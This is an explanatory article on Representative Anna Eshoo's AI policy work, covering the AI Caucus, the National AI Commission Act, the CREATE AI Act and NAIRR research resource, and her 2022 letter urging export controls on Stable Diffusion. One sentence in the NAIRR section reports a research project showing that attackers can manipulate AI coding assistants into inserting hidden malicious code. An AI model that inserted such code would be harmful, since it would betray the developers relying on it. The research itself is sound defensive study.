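# Anna Eshoo's work on artificial intelligence in the US House, including the 2022 Stable Diffusion letter

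## Eshoo's posts in Congress and what they let her do on AI

Anna Eshoo is a Democratic politician who represented part of Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. Her district's number changed twice as California redrew its map. It was last the 16th, which covered parts of Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, according to Nextgov's *Longtime Silicon Valley representative announces retirement* (2023). She spent three decades on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Roll Call's *Anna Eshoo looks back on 32 years in Congress* (2024), and for part of that time was the senior Democrat on its Communications and Technology Subcommittee. She chaired the committee's Health Subcommittee from 2019 through 2022 and then became its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Earlier in her career she also sat on the House Science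 Committee. In February 2024 House leaders appointed her to a 24-member bipartisan Task Force on AI.

Most of her AI work dates from 2020 onwards. She tried to create a shared national research facility for AI by law, through what became the CREATE AI Act. In September 2022 she asked the White House to act against open releases of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2024 she introduced a bill on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that falsely show real people.

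A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. Anyone can download an open model's weights, run the model on their own machine and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can filter requests or cut someone off. Stable Diffusion (open) and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (closed) are both text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a user's typed description. Dual-use technology has both legitimate and dangerous uses, though trade lawyers use the term more narrowly for things with both civilian and military uses.

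### Letters, bills, hearings and caucuses

A single House member cannot order an agency or a company to do anything. She can write a letter, which may win press coverage and perhaps a reply, but the recipient doesn't have to act on it. A bill can bind people, but only if it becomes law. Normally a committee must first hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. Then the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Most bills never reach markup.

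At hearings, members question witnesses and put statements on the record. Hearings don't change the law, but people drafting later bills can draw on that record. Caucuses have even less formal power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023) classifies them as informal organizations of members. Caucuses can brief colleagues and suggest ideas to committees, but they cannot mark up a bill or send one to the floor.

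What Eshoo could do also depended on which party controlled the House, because committee chairs come from the majority and decide which hearings take place and which bills get a markup. Eshoo chaired a subcommittee until the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Republicans took control of the House about five weeks later. So by the time her colleagues were eager to discuss AI, she needed Republican chairs to agree to any hearing or markup.

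### Which committee gets an AI bill

No House committee has sole jurisdiction over AI. Doris Matsui, the senior Democrat on the communications subcommittee, said at a hearing that AI was too far-reaching to fit neatly into any one committee (Matsui 2023, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). The House parliamentarian, acting on the Speaker's behalf, refers each bill according to what it would make the government do.

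Energy and Commerce handles telecommunications, technology and energy policy, public health, and food and drugs (Neenan, 2023). Bills that regulate companies' use of AI on consumers tend to go there. Yvette Clarke's 2023 Algorithmic Accountability Act, for example, would have had the Federal Trade Commission require companies to assess the impact of automated decision systems. The Science Committee oversees civilian research and the agencies that fund or support it, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

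Eshoo's research bill would have had the National Science Foundation set up a facility for researchers and students, and would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology a role in testing AI systems. Because the bill regulated nobody, it fell to the Science Committee, where Eshoo no longer had a seat. She had an ally in Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who cosponsored the bill and sat on both that committee and hers. But the Science chairman, Frank Lucas, decided whether to take up the bill, and he did not do so until September 2024.

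### The AI Caucus

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a bipartisan group that briefs lawmakers on the technology and its effects. Education was part of its mission well before Eshoo led it. When the caucus had 24 members, MeriTalk quoted an earlier co-chair, the Texas Republican Pete Olson, as saying the job was to "educate, then legislate".

Eshoo was almost certainly vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus when she wrote to the White House about Stable Diffusion in September 2022. The caucus had named her and the Texas Republican Michael McCaul as vice chairs under the co-chairs, Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez. In the same undated announcement, the caucus promised a project called AI Across America. An event listing on TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics* puts the project's kickoff, with Eshoo taking part, on 2 June 2022. McNerney and Gonzalez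 left Congress at the end of that year, and Eshoo and McCaul became co-chairs in January 2023.

The caucus they took over had 32 of the House's 435 members in February 2023, according to Goba's *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (2023). It planned to recruit more members, get aides who understood AI into congressional offices and build education programmes for everyone else. In March it ran an AI primer with IBM and Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who headed the nonprofit SeedAI. The primer was meant to remedy "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is", according to the invitation quoted in Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023).

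Eshoo held the same view. "We need to bring people in to educate us," she told Time, and she asked how anyone could decide on legislation without understanding AI and its reach. Time reported that she hosted briefings for lawmakers and staff with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in January 2023 and with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May.

Eshoo's part in the Altman briefing is a little unclear. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023), published a few days beforehand, described his visit as the latest effort by House leadership, which had brought in two MIT professors for an all-members session in April. Altman may have spoken more than once in the month he visited, or the caucus and the leadership may have shared the event. In either case, Eshoo was one of several people running AI lessons for Congress that spring.

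It is fair to worry about the influence of IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped teach Congress about AI and would have been subject to any rules it wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) described a particular bind for Eshoo and two other Silicon Valley Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who all supported regulating the technology companies that drove their districts' economies. *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'* (Barnabi, 2023) noted that Anthropic and Microsoft also backed the CREATE AI Act. This is weak evidence of capture, though, because the bill was meant to give universities and nonprofits computing power that only a few large companies had, and in early 2023 it would have been hard to brief Congress on the newest models without inviting the people who built them.

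Eshoo pursued legislation alongside education, and put her name to three AI bills within six weeks in mid-2023. The first, on 20 June, would have created a national commission. The second, on 18 July, would have had a federal health preparedness agency study whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens. The third, on 28 July, was the CREATE AI Act. The Congressional AI Caucus has continued without her, and its chairs in 2026 are McCaul, Obernolte, Matsui and Don Beyer of Virginia.

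### Her record in the 2023 hearings

The Energy and Commerce Committee held a series of AI hearings in autumn 2023. They covered data privacy in October, communications on 14 November and health care on 29 November. On 13 December, the full committee heard from officials from the Energy, Commerce and Health departments.

Eshoo has only one published statement from the series, for the health hearing. This is partly because prepared opening statements go to the chair and ranking member, and Health was the only subcommittee where she held either post. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023), a law firm's one-paragraph summary of the December hearing, lists six members who joined the committee's leaders in calling for a national privacy standard. Eshoo is not among them, but the summary is too short to show that she stayed silent. House Energy and Commerce Democrats'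 *Hearing on "Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care"* (2023) includes a livestream and two prepared statements but no transcript of her questions to the five witnesses.

*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Eshoo, 2023) came eight days after Eshoo announced her retirement, and she spent a good part of it thanking colleagues. On AI, she began with the promise of more efficient care and less burden on doctors, and mentioned recent headlines about tumour diagnosis and drug discovery. She then raised two problems.

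The first problem was in insurance, where Eshoo cited news reports and a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth Group had used an algorithm to wrongly deny care to people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health plan for older Americans, against their doctors' recommendations. The other was in children's medical imaging. She said regulators had authorized no computer-aided radiology products for detection, triage or diagnosis in children. "Children are not little adults," she said, and she told colleagues she was working on a proposal.

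These problems call for different remedies. If the lawsuit's claims were true, an insurer was relying on a tool it should have kept in check, while the radiologists had no tool they could safely use. Eshoo proposed no rule for insurers. She closed by asking committee members to cosponsor her research bill, arguing that a few very large companies held the resources for AI and that medicine needed a share. She did not mention open models, image generators or deepfakes in the statement.

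The hearing led to no quick action. Many members said they needed more information before the committee could act, according to *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing* by the AAMC, which represents US medical schools. The subcommittee returned to the subject in September 2025, after Eshoo had left, and Griffith (2025) still called such hearings "educational" in *Chairman H. Morgan Griffith Opening Statement*.

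### The National AI Commission Act

The commission bill was mainly Ted Lieu's project. Lieu, a California Democrat, had told Goba in February 2023 that he would act "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about". Four months later he introduced the bill with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, joined them in announcing it.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) set up a body of 20 commissioners, ten from each party:

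- The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and the Senate would appoint three members each, which makes twelve.
- The president would appoint the other eight. Four of those had to come from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in the two chambers, who would each submit five names for the president to pick two.

Every commissioner needed a background in at least one of four fields: computer science or AI, civil society, industry and workforce, or government. No single field could account for a majority of the commissioners, so neither the technology industry nor the security agencies could have controlled the commission alone.

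The commission would have sent three reports to Congress and the president. An interim report, due six months after the last appointment, would have proposed any urgent action. The final report, due six months after that, would have recommended a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". A follow-up report a year later would have revised it. The sponsors wanted the framework to sort AI uses by risk, from unacceptable to minimal, much as the European Union was then doing in its AI Act. They also wanted the commission to advise on whether the government needed a new structure to oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

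The sponsors seem to have expected the obvious objection that a commission gives Congress an excuse to wait, because the bill opens with a statement that it should not stop Congress from legislating in the meantime. The timetable was also fairly quick. If the bill had become law on the day they introduced it, the final report would have been due by about August 2024, while Eshoo was still in office.

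The commission's powers look like a bigger weakness. The bill required federal agencies to hand over information on request, but it gave the commission no subpoena power. If the commission could not get testimony or documents, its remedy was to notify the relevant committees of Congress. The bill also set no budget. The binding framework would have taken effect only if Congress passed it as a separate law.

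The House referred the bill to the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and that was its last recorded action. The bill had bipartisan support. ProPublica's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists nine cosponsors, five Democrats and four Republicans. When the Science Committee marked up nine bills in September 2024, Lucas included the CREATE AI Act and a newer AI bill from Obernolte and Lieu, but not the commission bill. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

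The AI Task Force had probably reduced the need for the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the Task Force in February 2024. Obernolte and Lieu led it, and Eshoo was one of its twelve Democrats. It delivered its report on 17 December 2024, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The Task Force could start work without a new law, but its members were all sitting lawmakers, while the bill had also called for specialists from outside Congress.

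Lieu eventually became a co-chair of the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democrats set up in December 2025. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of Josh Gottheimer, lists writing the party's AI agenda and educating its members among the commission's tasks. The commission is a party body, with no Republican appointees and no duty to report to Congress or the president.

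## The National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act, 2020 to 2026

Eshoo wanted the government to create the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and software that researchers could apply to use. She argued that access to the computing needed for AI research was "limited to only a few large technology companies", as Fox News quoted her in 2023. A congressional aide compared the resource to the Hubble telescope, on which scientists could request time for their own research. The aide said Congress was worried that if only very rich companies built AI systems, those systems would come under pressure to serve a profit motive. Eshoo had also argued, in her September 2022 letter on Stable Diffusion, that wider access reduces the incentive to release unsafe models.

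### The 2020 task force law

Eshoo began with a bill to plan the resource, which she introduced on 4 June 2020 with Anthony Gonzalez, the Ohio Republican who later co-chaired the AI Caucus, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020) described the goal as a "national research cloud". Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, sponsored a companion bill, and Portman argued that the country needed the cloud to stay ahead of China. A group of prominent universities backed the proposal, according to MeriTalk.

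The House's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* called for a task force of 12 technical experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations. They would work out who should own and govern the resource, how to protect privacy and security, and how to pay for it, including through partnerships with companies.

Congress included the task force from Eshoo's bill in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a division of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so members often use it to pass measures that might never get a floor vote alone. The fiscal 2021 act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The provision kept the core of Eshoo's bill, directing the task force to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of a national resource and propose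 a roadmap for it.

### What the task force proposed

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) launched the task force in June 2021. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business. They held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Eshoo's bill had allowed nine months from the last appointment to the final report, but the work took about 18.

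In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force recommended creating the resource. It said the concentration of computing and data was causing a "brain drain" from universities to a few rich companies. In the proposed federation, outside providers would own most of the machines, and researchers would reach them all through one portal. An open zone would serve ordinary research, and a secure zone would hold legally protected data. Students and researchers at American universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses would be eligible to use it.

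One federal agency would house the resource, and a steering committee of officials from several agencies would set its direction. An independent organization would run it day to day. According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), a federal agency could award researchers time on the machines from its own quota, or researchers could apply for time through peer review, with separate tracks for small startup projects and large ones.

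The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years, an average of roughly $440 million a year. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for the resources themselves, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the hardware current. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million. Federal News Network reported that, with enough money, the resource could start operating within 21 months.

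### What the 2023 bill would have done

The "CREATE" in the CREATE AI Act stands for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment". Eshoo introduced the bill, H.R. 5077, on 28 July 2023. Heinrich and three other senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) a day earlier. LegiScan's *US HB5077* (2023) lists the two bills as the same.

The U.S. House's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* followed the task force's plan closely. NSF would have had a year to set up the resource. A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the OSTP director, would have approved the operating plan, requested the budget and reviewed performance at least once a year. An office inside NSF, with at least three full-time staff, would have supervised a nongovernmental operator chosen by competition, and could have replaced it if it did poorly. Advisory committees would have included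 people from companies, universities and public interest groups.

The bill required four kinds of resource:

- **Computing:** a mix of on-site machines and commercial cloud services, plus an interface through which researchers could use AI models.
- **Data:** curated datasets, repositories and a commons for sharing data, code and models.
- **Training and tools:** teaching materials, technical support and outreach to groups underrepresented in science and engineering.
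- **Testbeds:** facilities for measuring and testing AI systems, which NSF would arrange with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Under the bill, researchers, teachers and students could use the resource if they were based in the United States and belonged to a university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research centre. Small businesses qualified only if they had already received federal funding, a narrower rule than the task force had suggested. NSF and OSTP could add other categories. The bill barred anyone working for any of a few foreign governments, including China's and Russia's.

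Eshoo's bill also required that a "significant percentage" of each year's computing go to projects mainly about safety, privacy, ethics, civil rights or other topics in the public interest. The people running the resource would set the percentage. When demand exceeded supply, the public-interest projects would get priority. Users would get a free tier and might have to pay for anything beyond it.

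The CREATE AI Act authorized no specific sum. Congress usually creates a programme in one law, which may set a spending level, and provides the money in a separate appropriations law. A figure in the bill would therefore not have guaranteed funding, but appropriators would have known how much the sponsors thought the programme needed. Heinrich's spokesman told Fox News that the bill did not endorse the $440 million estimate, though he called it a "useful sense of scale".

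*CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, raised concerns that agencies would have overlapping responsibilities for funding and oversight, and that the programme might impose requirements on diversity and inclusion. The first concern has some merit, because the steering subcommittee and the NSF office would both have helped choose the operator, set performance measures and find resources.

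Another objection is that the bill would have sent public money to the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. It called for using commercial cloud providers, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI among the endorsers, along with Google and IBM, which both sell cloud computing. The task force's answer was to have providers compete for federal funding and to use conventional supercomputers as well as clouds. That would limit the subsidy, but the bill did not cap the cloud companies' share.

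### The pilot since January 2024

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 directing NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024. Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot kept running, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

In 2025 FedScoop counted more than 490 projects in the NAIRR pilot, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* later reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors. By September 2026 the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to a vendor's blog post, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. Because the last figure includes educators, comparing it with the earlier ones probably overstates the growth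 in research projects.

These counts don't measure how much computing the pilot has supplied, because a team that used a cloud account for a month counts the same as one that trained a large model. NSF's anniversary article gives no total for computing, but it describes individual projects. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found that this was a real risk. A Cornell team built a simulated environment in which AI models tie and untie knots, and found that performance fell as the knots got harder. Other teams worked on identifying farm pests and planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

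This is useful work, and NSF says many of the teams would have found it difficult or impossible otherwise. But it is far from building models that compete with the largest companies' own. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office, said that companies like Google and Meta invested tens of billions of dollars in research each year. If one such company spent $20 billion, a low estimate, the full $440 million a year would have come to about 2% of that. The comparison is rough, because research budgets also cover salaries and other expenses besides computing, and it predates the surge in AI spending.

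The resource is probably too small to matter for training frontier models, and Eshoo oversold it when she said it would give researchers the tools to develop "cutting-edge AI systems". The case is much stronger for testing models, studying how they work and applying them in other sciences, all of which can cost far less than training a leading model from scratch. Her bill would also have favoured these kinds of project.

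NSF has since taken a step towards making the programme last. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Granted AI reported. That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force had budgeted for the operator, though the two jobs may differ. A five-year agreement also seems too short to call permanent. NSF can run the programme under its existing powers, but without a law a later director could wind it down.

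### No vote in 2024, and a new sponsor in 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the Senate version of the 2023 bill on 31 July 2024, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). The House Science Committee approved Eshoo's version by voice vote on 11 September, by which time it had 68 cosponsors, 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans. In opening remarks published by the House committee, its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, presented the bill as a way to let the pilot's research continue and said that none of the nine AI bills before the committee that day imposed regulations.

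Neither chamber held a floor vote, and BillTrack50's *US HR5077* (2023) records the bill as dead on 3 January 2025, the day Eshoo left Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, later said it had been "ready for the finish line". There was no obvious organized opposition. The bill more likely failed because a small research bill needs to be attached to a larger one to pass, as the task force measure was attached to the defence act in 2020.

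Jay Obernolte, who had cosponsored Eshoo's bill, took over as lead sponsor and reintroduced it with Don Beyer in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) added a section allowing the NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from the private sector. The sponsors said the resource would therefore not need "a massive new federal expenditure", according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). They expected partners to donate cloud computing, storage, datasets and models.

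The new version permits donations without ruling out appropriations, although MeriTalk (2025) described it as running on donations instead of new federal funding. Eshoo's version had already allowed contributions in kind from "Federal agencies or other entities". The changes were the permission to take cash and the sponsors' suggestion that donations could provide much of the funding.

The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, thought this was risky. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) argued that if Congress appropriated nothing, NSF would have to take the money from its other programmes, and that donations were unlikely to make up the difference. NSF was then facing possible cuts to its budget and staff. CRA questioned whether maintaining NAIRR without federal support was prudent.

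Another problem with donated cloud credits is that a company can stop giving them. A lab that has built its work around that company's cloud may then have to pay or start again. The sponsors replied that donations use existing infrastructure, and the pilot has kept a wide group of private partners so far. But it has relied on federal agencies throughout, so it does not show whether donations alone would be enough.

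The 2025 text also removed the references to groups underrepresented in science and most mentions of civil rights. These cuts addressed one of the American Action Forum's concerns. The text kept the priority for research on safety and ethics.

### The slimmer versions of 2026

Both 2026 versions cut the bill back much further. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) on 29 April with Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker. In June the House Science Committee took up a rewritten text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). The table compares the four versions. For the House rewrite, it uses the 22 June draft, which the committee amended before approving it.

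| | House and Senate, July 2023 | House, March 2025 | Senate, April 2026 | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's duty to set up the NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | Within a year | Only if its director finds the pilot successful |
| Oversight | Steering subcommittee led by OSTP, plus an NSF office | Same | An NSF office | NSF director, in coordination with an existing interagency committee |
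| Priority for safety and ethics projects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Private contributions | In kind | Cash, services and property | In kind | In kind, and NSF must seek partners |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None | None |

The loss of the safety priority matters most for Eshoo's original purpose. The House draft still required training on safety and a review of resources for safety concerns, but under either 2026 text NSF could give all the computing time to subjects other than safety. The simpler structure does address the complaint about overlapping responsibilities, and NSF had by then run the pilot for two years without the bodies that Eshoo's bill prescribed.

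The condition in the House draft is odd because it does not define success. NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 proposed to study either the pilot's lessons or its early results, in one priority area. Neither study would determine whether the pilot as a whole had succeeded. In practice the director would have wide discretion, and one who disliked the programme could decline to establish it.

On 25 June 2026 the committee approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 0, and also approved a bill on deceptive AI content. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, credited Eshoo as the original author of the CREATE AI Act. Obernolte made much the same case as Eshoo had three years earlier. He warned that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced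 by House Science* (2026).

The bill appears to be still waiting for a House floor vote in December 2026. In early September, the committee vote was the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), and the Senate version was still in the Commerce Committee in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first. Obernolte could also write the NAIRR into law through a draft AI framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. But that draft would override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than creating a research programme that passed its last committee vote unanimously.

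## The September 2022 letter on Stable Diffusion and the use of export controls

Stability AI, a London startup, released the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Less than a month later, Eshoo urged the White House to use any powers it had, including export controls, against it and similar releases. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technical data go to foreign countries or foreign persons.

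The release let people run a capable image generator on home computers with fairly cheap hardware. Training took more than 250 high-end chips about a month and cost roughly $600,000, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. But the finished weights fit in a 4.2-gigabyte file.

Accounts differ on who released the model. Researchers at LMU Munich developed it with the New York video software company Runway, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. In *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI* (Mostaque, 2023), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Stability AI's founder and chief executive Emad Mostaque said the company had released it with research partners. Stability AI later attributed version 1.0 to the Munich group and version 1.5 to Runway, and said it had taken over exclusive development in late 2022. Eshoo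 held Stability AI alone responsible, which was understandable because Mostaque was the public face of the launch. But any official assigning legal responsibility would have had to work out the roles of three organizations in three countries.

### What Eshoo wrote

*Anna Eshoo's Public Statements on Issue*, part of Vote Smart's nonprofit archive of politicians' records, dates the letter to 20 September 2022. It was public by 22 September. Eshoo addressed it to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, the acting director of OSTP. The "NSA" in the headline stands for Sullivan's title, not the National Security Agency.

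Eshoo's letter, as reproduced by Vote Smart, began with reports of misuse. People had posted Stable Diffusion images of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms. Users of the message board 4chan had devoted several threads to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. Eshoo cited no case of people making sexual images of children with it, but thought this "both plausible and probable", a suspicion that later evidence supported. She said the extent of illegal use was unknowable because the model was open.

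She argued that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. This is the language of negligence, which covers a company that overlooked an obvious danger as well as one that saw it and carried on. Her main evidence was a message Mostaque had sent to users on the chat service Discord. He wrote that anyone who wanted to make sexual or offensive images should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". He then told users which GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would work.

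Eshoo read Mostaque's message as directions for misuse. It does show that he expected people to make sexual or offensive images. But he may mainly have wanted to keep them off the company's own service, and many such images are legal, so reading the message as encouraging crime goes too far.

Eshoo's weakest charge was that the company "took no discernable steps" against misuse before the release, since she herself described two: licence terms that didn't permit illegal content, and a tool meant to detect and block offensive images. She objected mainly that neither would prevent misuse, which is a fair criticism. Users could get around the filter because it came with the code they downloaded, and licence terms do little against people nobody can identify.

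Eshoo contrasted Stable Diffusion with the closed DALL-E 2, listing material that DALL-E 2 blocked and Stable Diffusion could make, including propaganda, violent imagery, pornography, disinformation and pictures that might violate corporate copyright. This list mixes crimes with material that American law largely protects. She also never defined an "unsafe" model, and a regulator would have needed a definition first.

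Eshoo commended Stability AI's aim of democratizing AI, and offered her own work on a national research cloud, which became the NAIRR, as a safer way to do it. She opposed letting companies profit from careless releases, and cited reports that Stability AI had released the model for funding purposes and was in talks to raise capital.

Near the end of the letter, Eshoo compared AI models to nuclear information and materials, which can produce energy or "horrible atrocities". The comparison explains why she called the models dual-use, but it is a poor guide to controlling them, because bomb material is scarce and governments can guard it, whereas anyone can copy a 4.2-gigabyte file in minutes. Nuclear knowledge is more like an AI model in this respect, and governments have found it harder to contain than the material.

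Eshoo ended the letter by asking the officials to use their existing powers against releases like Stable Diffusion and to brief her office on any further powers the executive branch might need. On export controls, she urged Sullivan and Nelson only to "investigate the possibility" of applying them to unsafe dual-use models. The White House does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Could export controls have stopped the release?

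Sullivan and Nelson did not run the export-control system. Congress gave export-control powers to the president, who exercises them mainly through the Commerce Department, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In 2022, the bureau's list of controlled items had no entry for AI model weights. The White House would have had to persuade Commerce to add one or to impose a requirement on Stability AI individually.

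The main obstacle was an exclusion for published material. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology and software generally fall outside the rules once they are available to the public, such as on a public website, without restrictions on further distribution. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* notes that whether an open model qualifies can depend on its licence. Stable Diffusion's licence barred certain uses but let people share copies, so the exclusion probably applied.

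It is less clear whether US rules covered the model. They apply to American-origin items, items exported from the United States, foreign items with more than a minimal share of US content, and some foreign items made directly with US technology or equipment. Runway is American, and the model's documentation lists the training hardware as Amazon cloud machines in the eastern United States, although the involvement of a Munich research group and a London company weakens the case. If the finished weights left a US data centre for Europe, Commerce could have argued that this was an export. Jurisdiction was therefore at least arguable, but the publication exclusion would probably have kept the model outside the rules.

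Export controls were also poorly suited to the harms Eshoo described. They govern transfers to foreign countries and foreign persons, but most of those harms could happen entirely within the United States. For example, an American who downloaded the model and made abusive images of a neighbour would not have exported anything. People had also been copying the weights for four weeks by the time she wrote, and a licence requirement could not have retrieved those copies.

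There is still a good case for her request. Anything posted on the open internet can be downloaded abroad, so a rule against unlicensed foreign transfers could in practice block an open release. Commerce has also narrowed the publication exclusion for other technologies, so that its rules cover some published encryption software and, since 2020, ready-to-use files posted online for 3D-printing guns. It could have written a similar exception for certain model weights.

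Such a rule would have had to be in place before the release, and a foreign developer with no American connection could have ignored it. It would also have raised free-speech questions. But Eshoo had asked which powers were missing, so she had allowed that existing law might fall short.

### Her critics and Stability AI's defence

Ryan Khurana attacked the letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, so he had a commercial interest in light regulation. Khurana argued that the government should punish people who use a tool illegally, and not restrict the tool itself unless its makers built it for harm. He pointed out that people can also make grotesque pictures with Photoshop, and that the First Amendment protects much offensive speech.

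He also thought Eshoo had overlooked the benefits. Stability AI sold access to a filtered version at low cost, and within two months other developers had built many products on it. Others had used the open code to rebuild features of DALL-E 2 far more cheaply. He added that the same technology could help people detect illegal images and prove that a picture was authentic.

Khurana is right that restricting the model would have burdened many harmless users. But punishing offenders works only if the police can find them, and Eshoo argued that nobody could see what people made on their own machines. Photoshop is also not a close comparison, because making a convincing fake takes skill and time in Photoshop but only a typed sentence in Stable Diffusion. His forecast that computing power would soon stop determining who leads in AI has proved wrong for the leading models, though cheap image generators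 did spread.

In *The coming AI 'culture war'* (2023), Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, treated the letter as one sign of a split among AI developers. Some wanted to release models gradually through their own services, watch how people used them and improve the controls. Others wanted to publish the weights so that outsiders could scrutinize the research and build on it quickly. Law took neither side. He thought safety concerns were real but the norms still unsettled, and he wanted both camps to pay more attention to the millions of people using the systems.

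In May 2023, Mostaque told the Senate in Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* that open models would improve safety through transparency, foster competition and help keep the United States ahead. Transparency helps researchers find a model's flaws, but it does much less to address the problem in Eshoo's letter, where users cause harm with a model that works as intended.

### From images to biosecurity

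Eshoo soon applied the same reasoning to biology. On 18 October 2022 she sent a second letter to the National Security Advisor and OSTP, which she announced a week later, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. She referred again to Stable Diffusion and urged officials to be as vigilant about dual-use AI as about physical resources such as molecules. Biological risks were a more natural subject for a letter to national security officials than pornography. In July 2023 she and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have had a health agency study the danger. In a statement reproduced by Vote Smart, she warned that people could use AI to design "new, lethal biological agents" or resurrect old pathogens. The bill put no limits on releasing models, and it never became law.

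### The January 2025 rule

Commerce first put model weights under export controls in January 2025, ten days after Eshoo left Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Commerce would deny licences by default for most destinations, with easier terms for the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The rule also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules, which would have settled much of the jurisdiction question for closed models. It placed no new limits on foreigners using a model through an app or a developer's service.

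Eshoo wanted controls on open releases because anyone could misuse them, but the rule exempted published weights. Commerce instead controlled closed models, because theft or diversion could put them in the wrong hands. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models, such as allowing small research groups to study safety, outweighed the risks.

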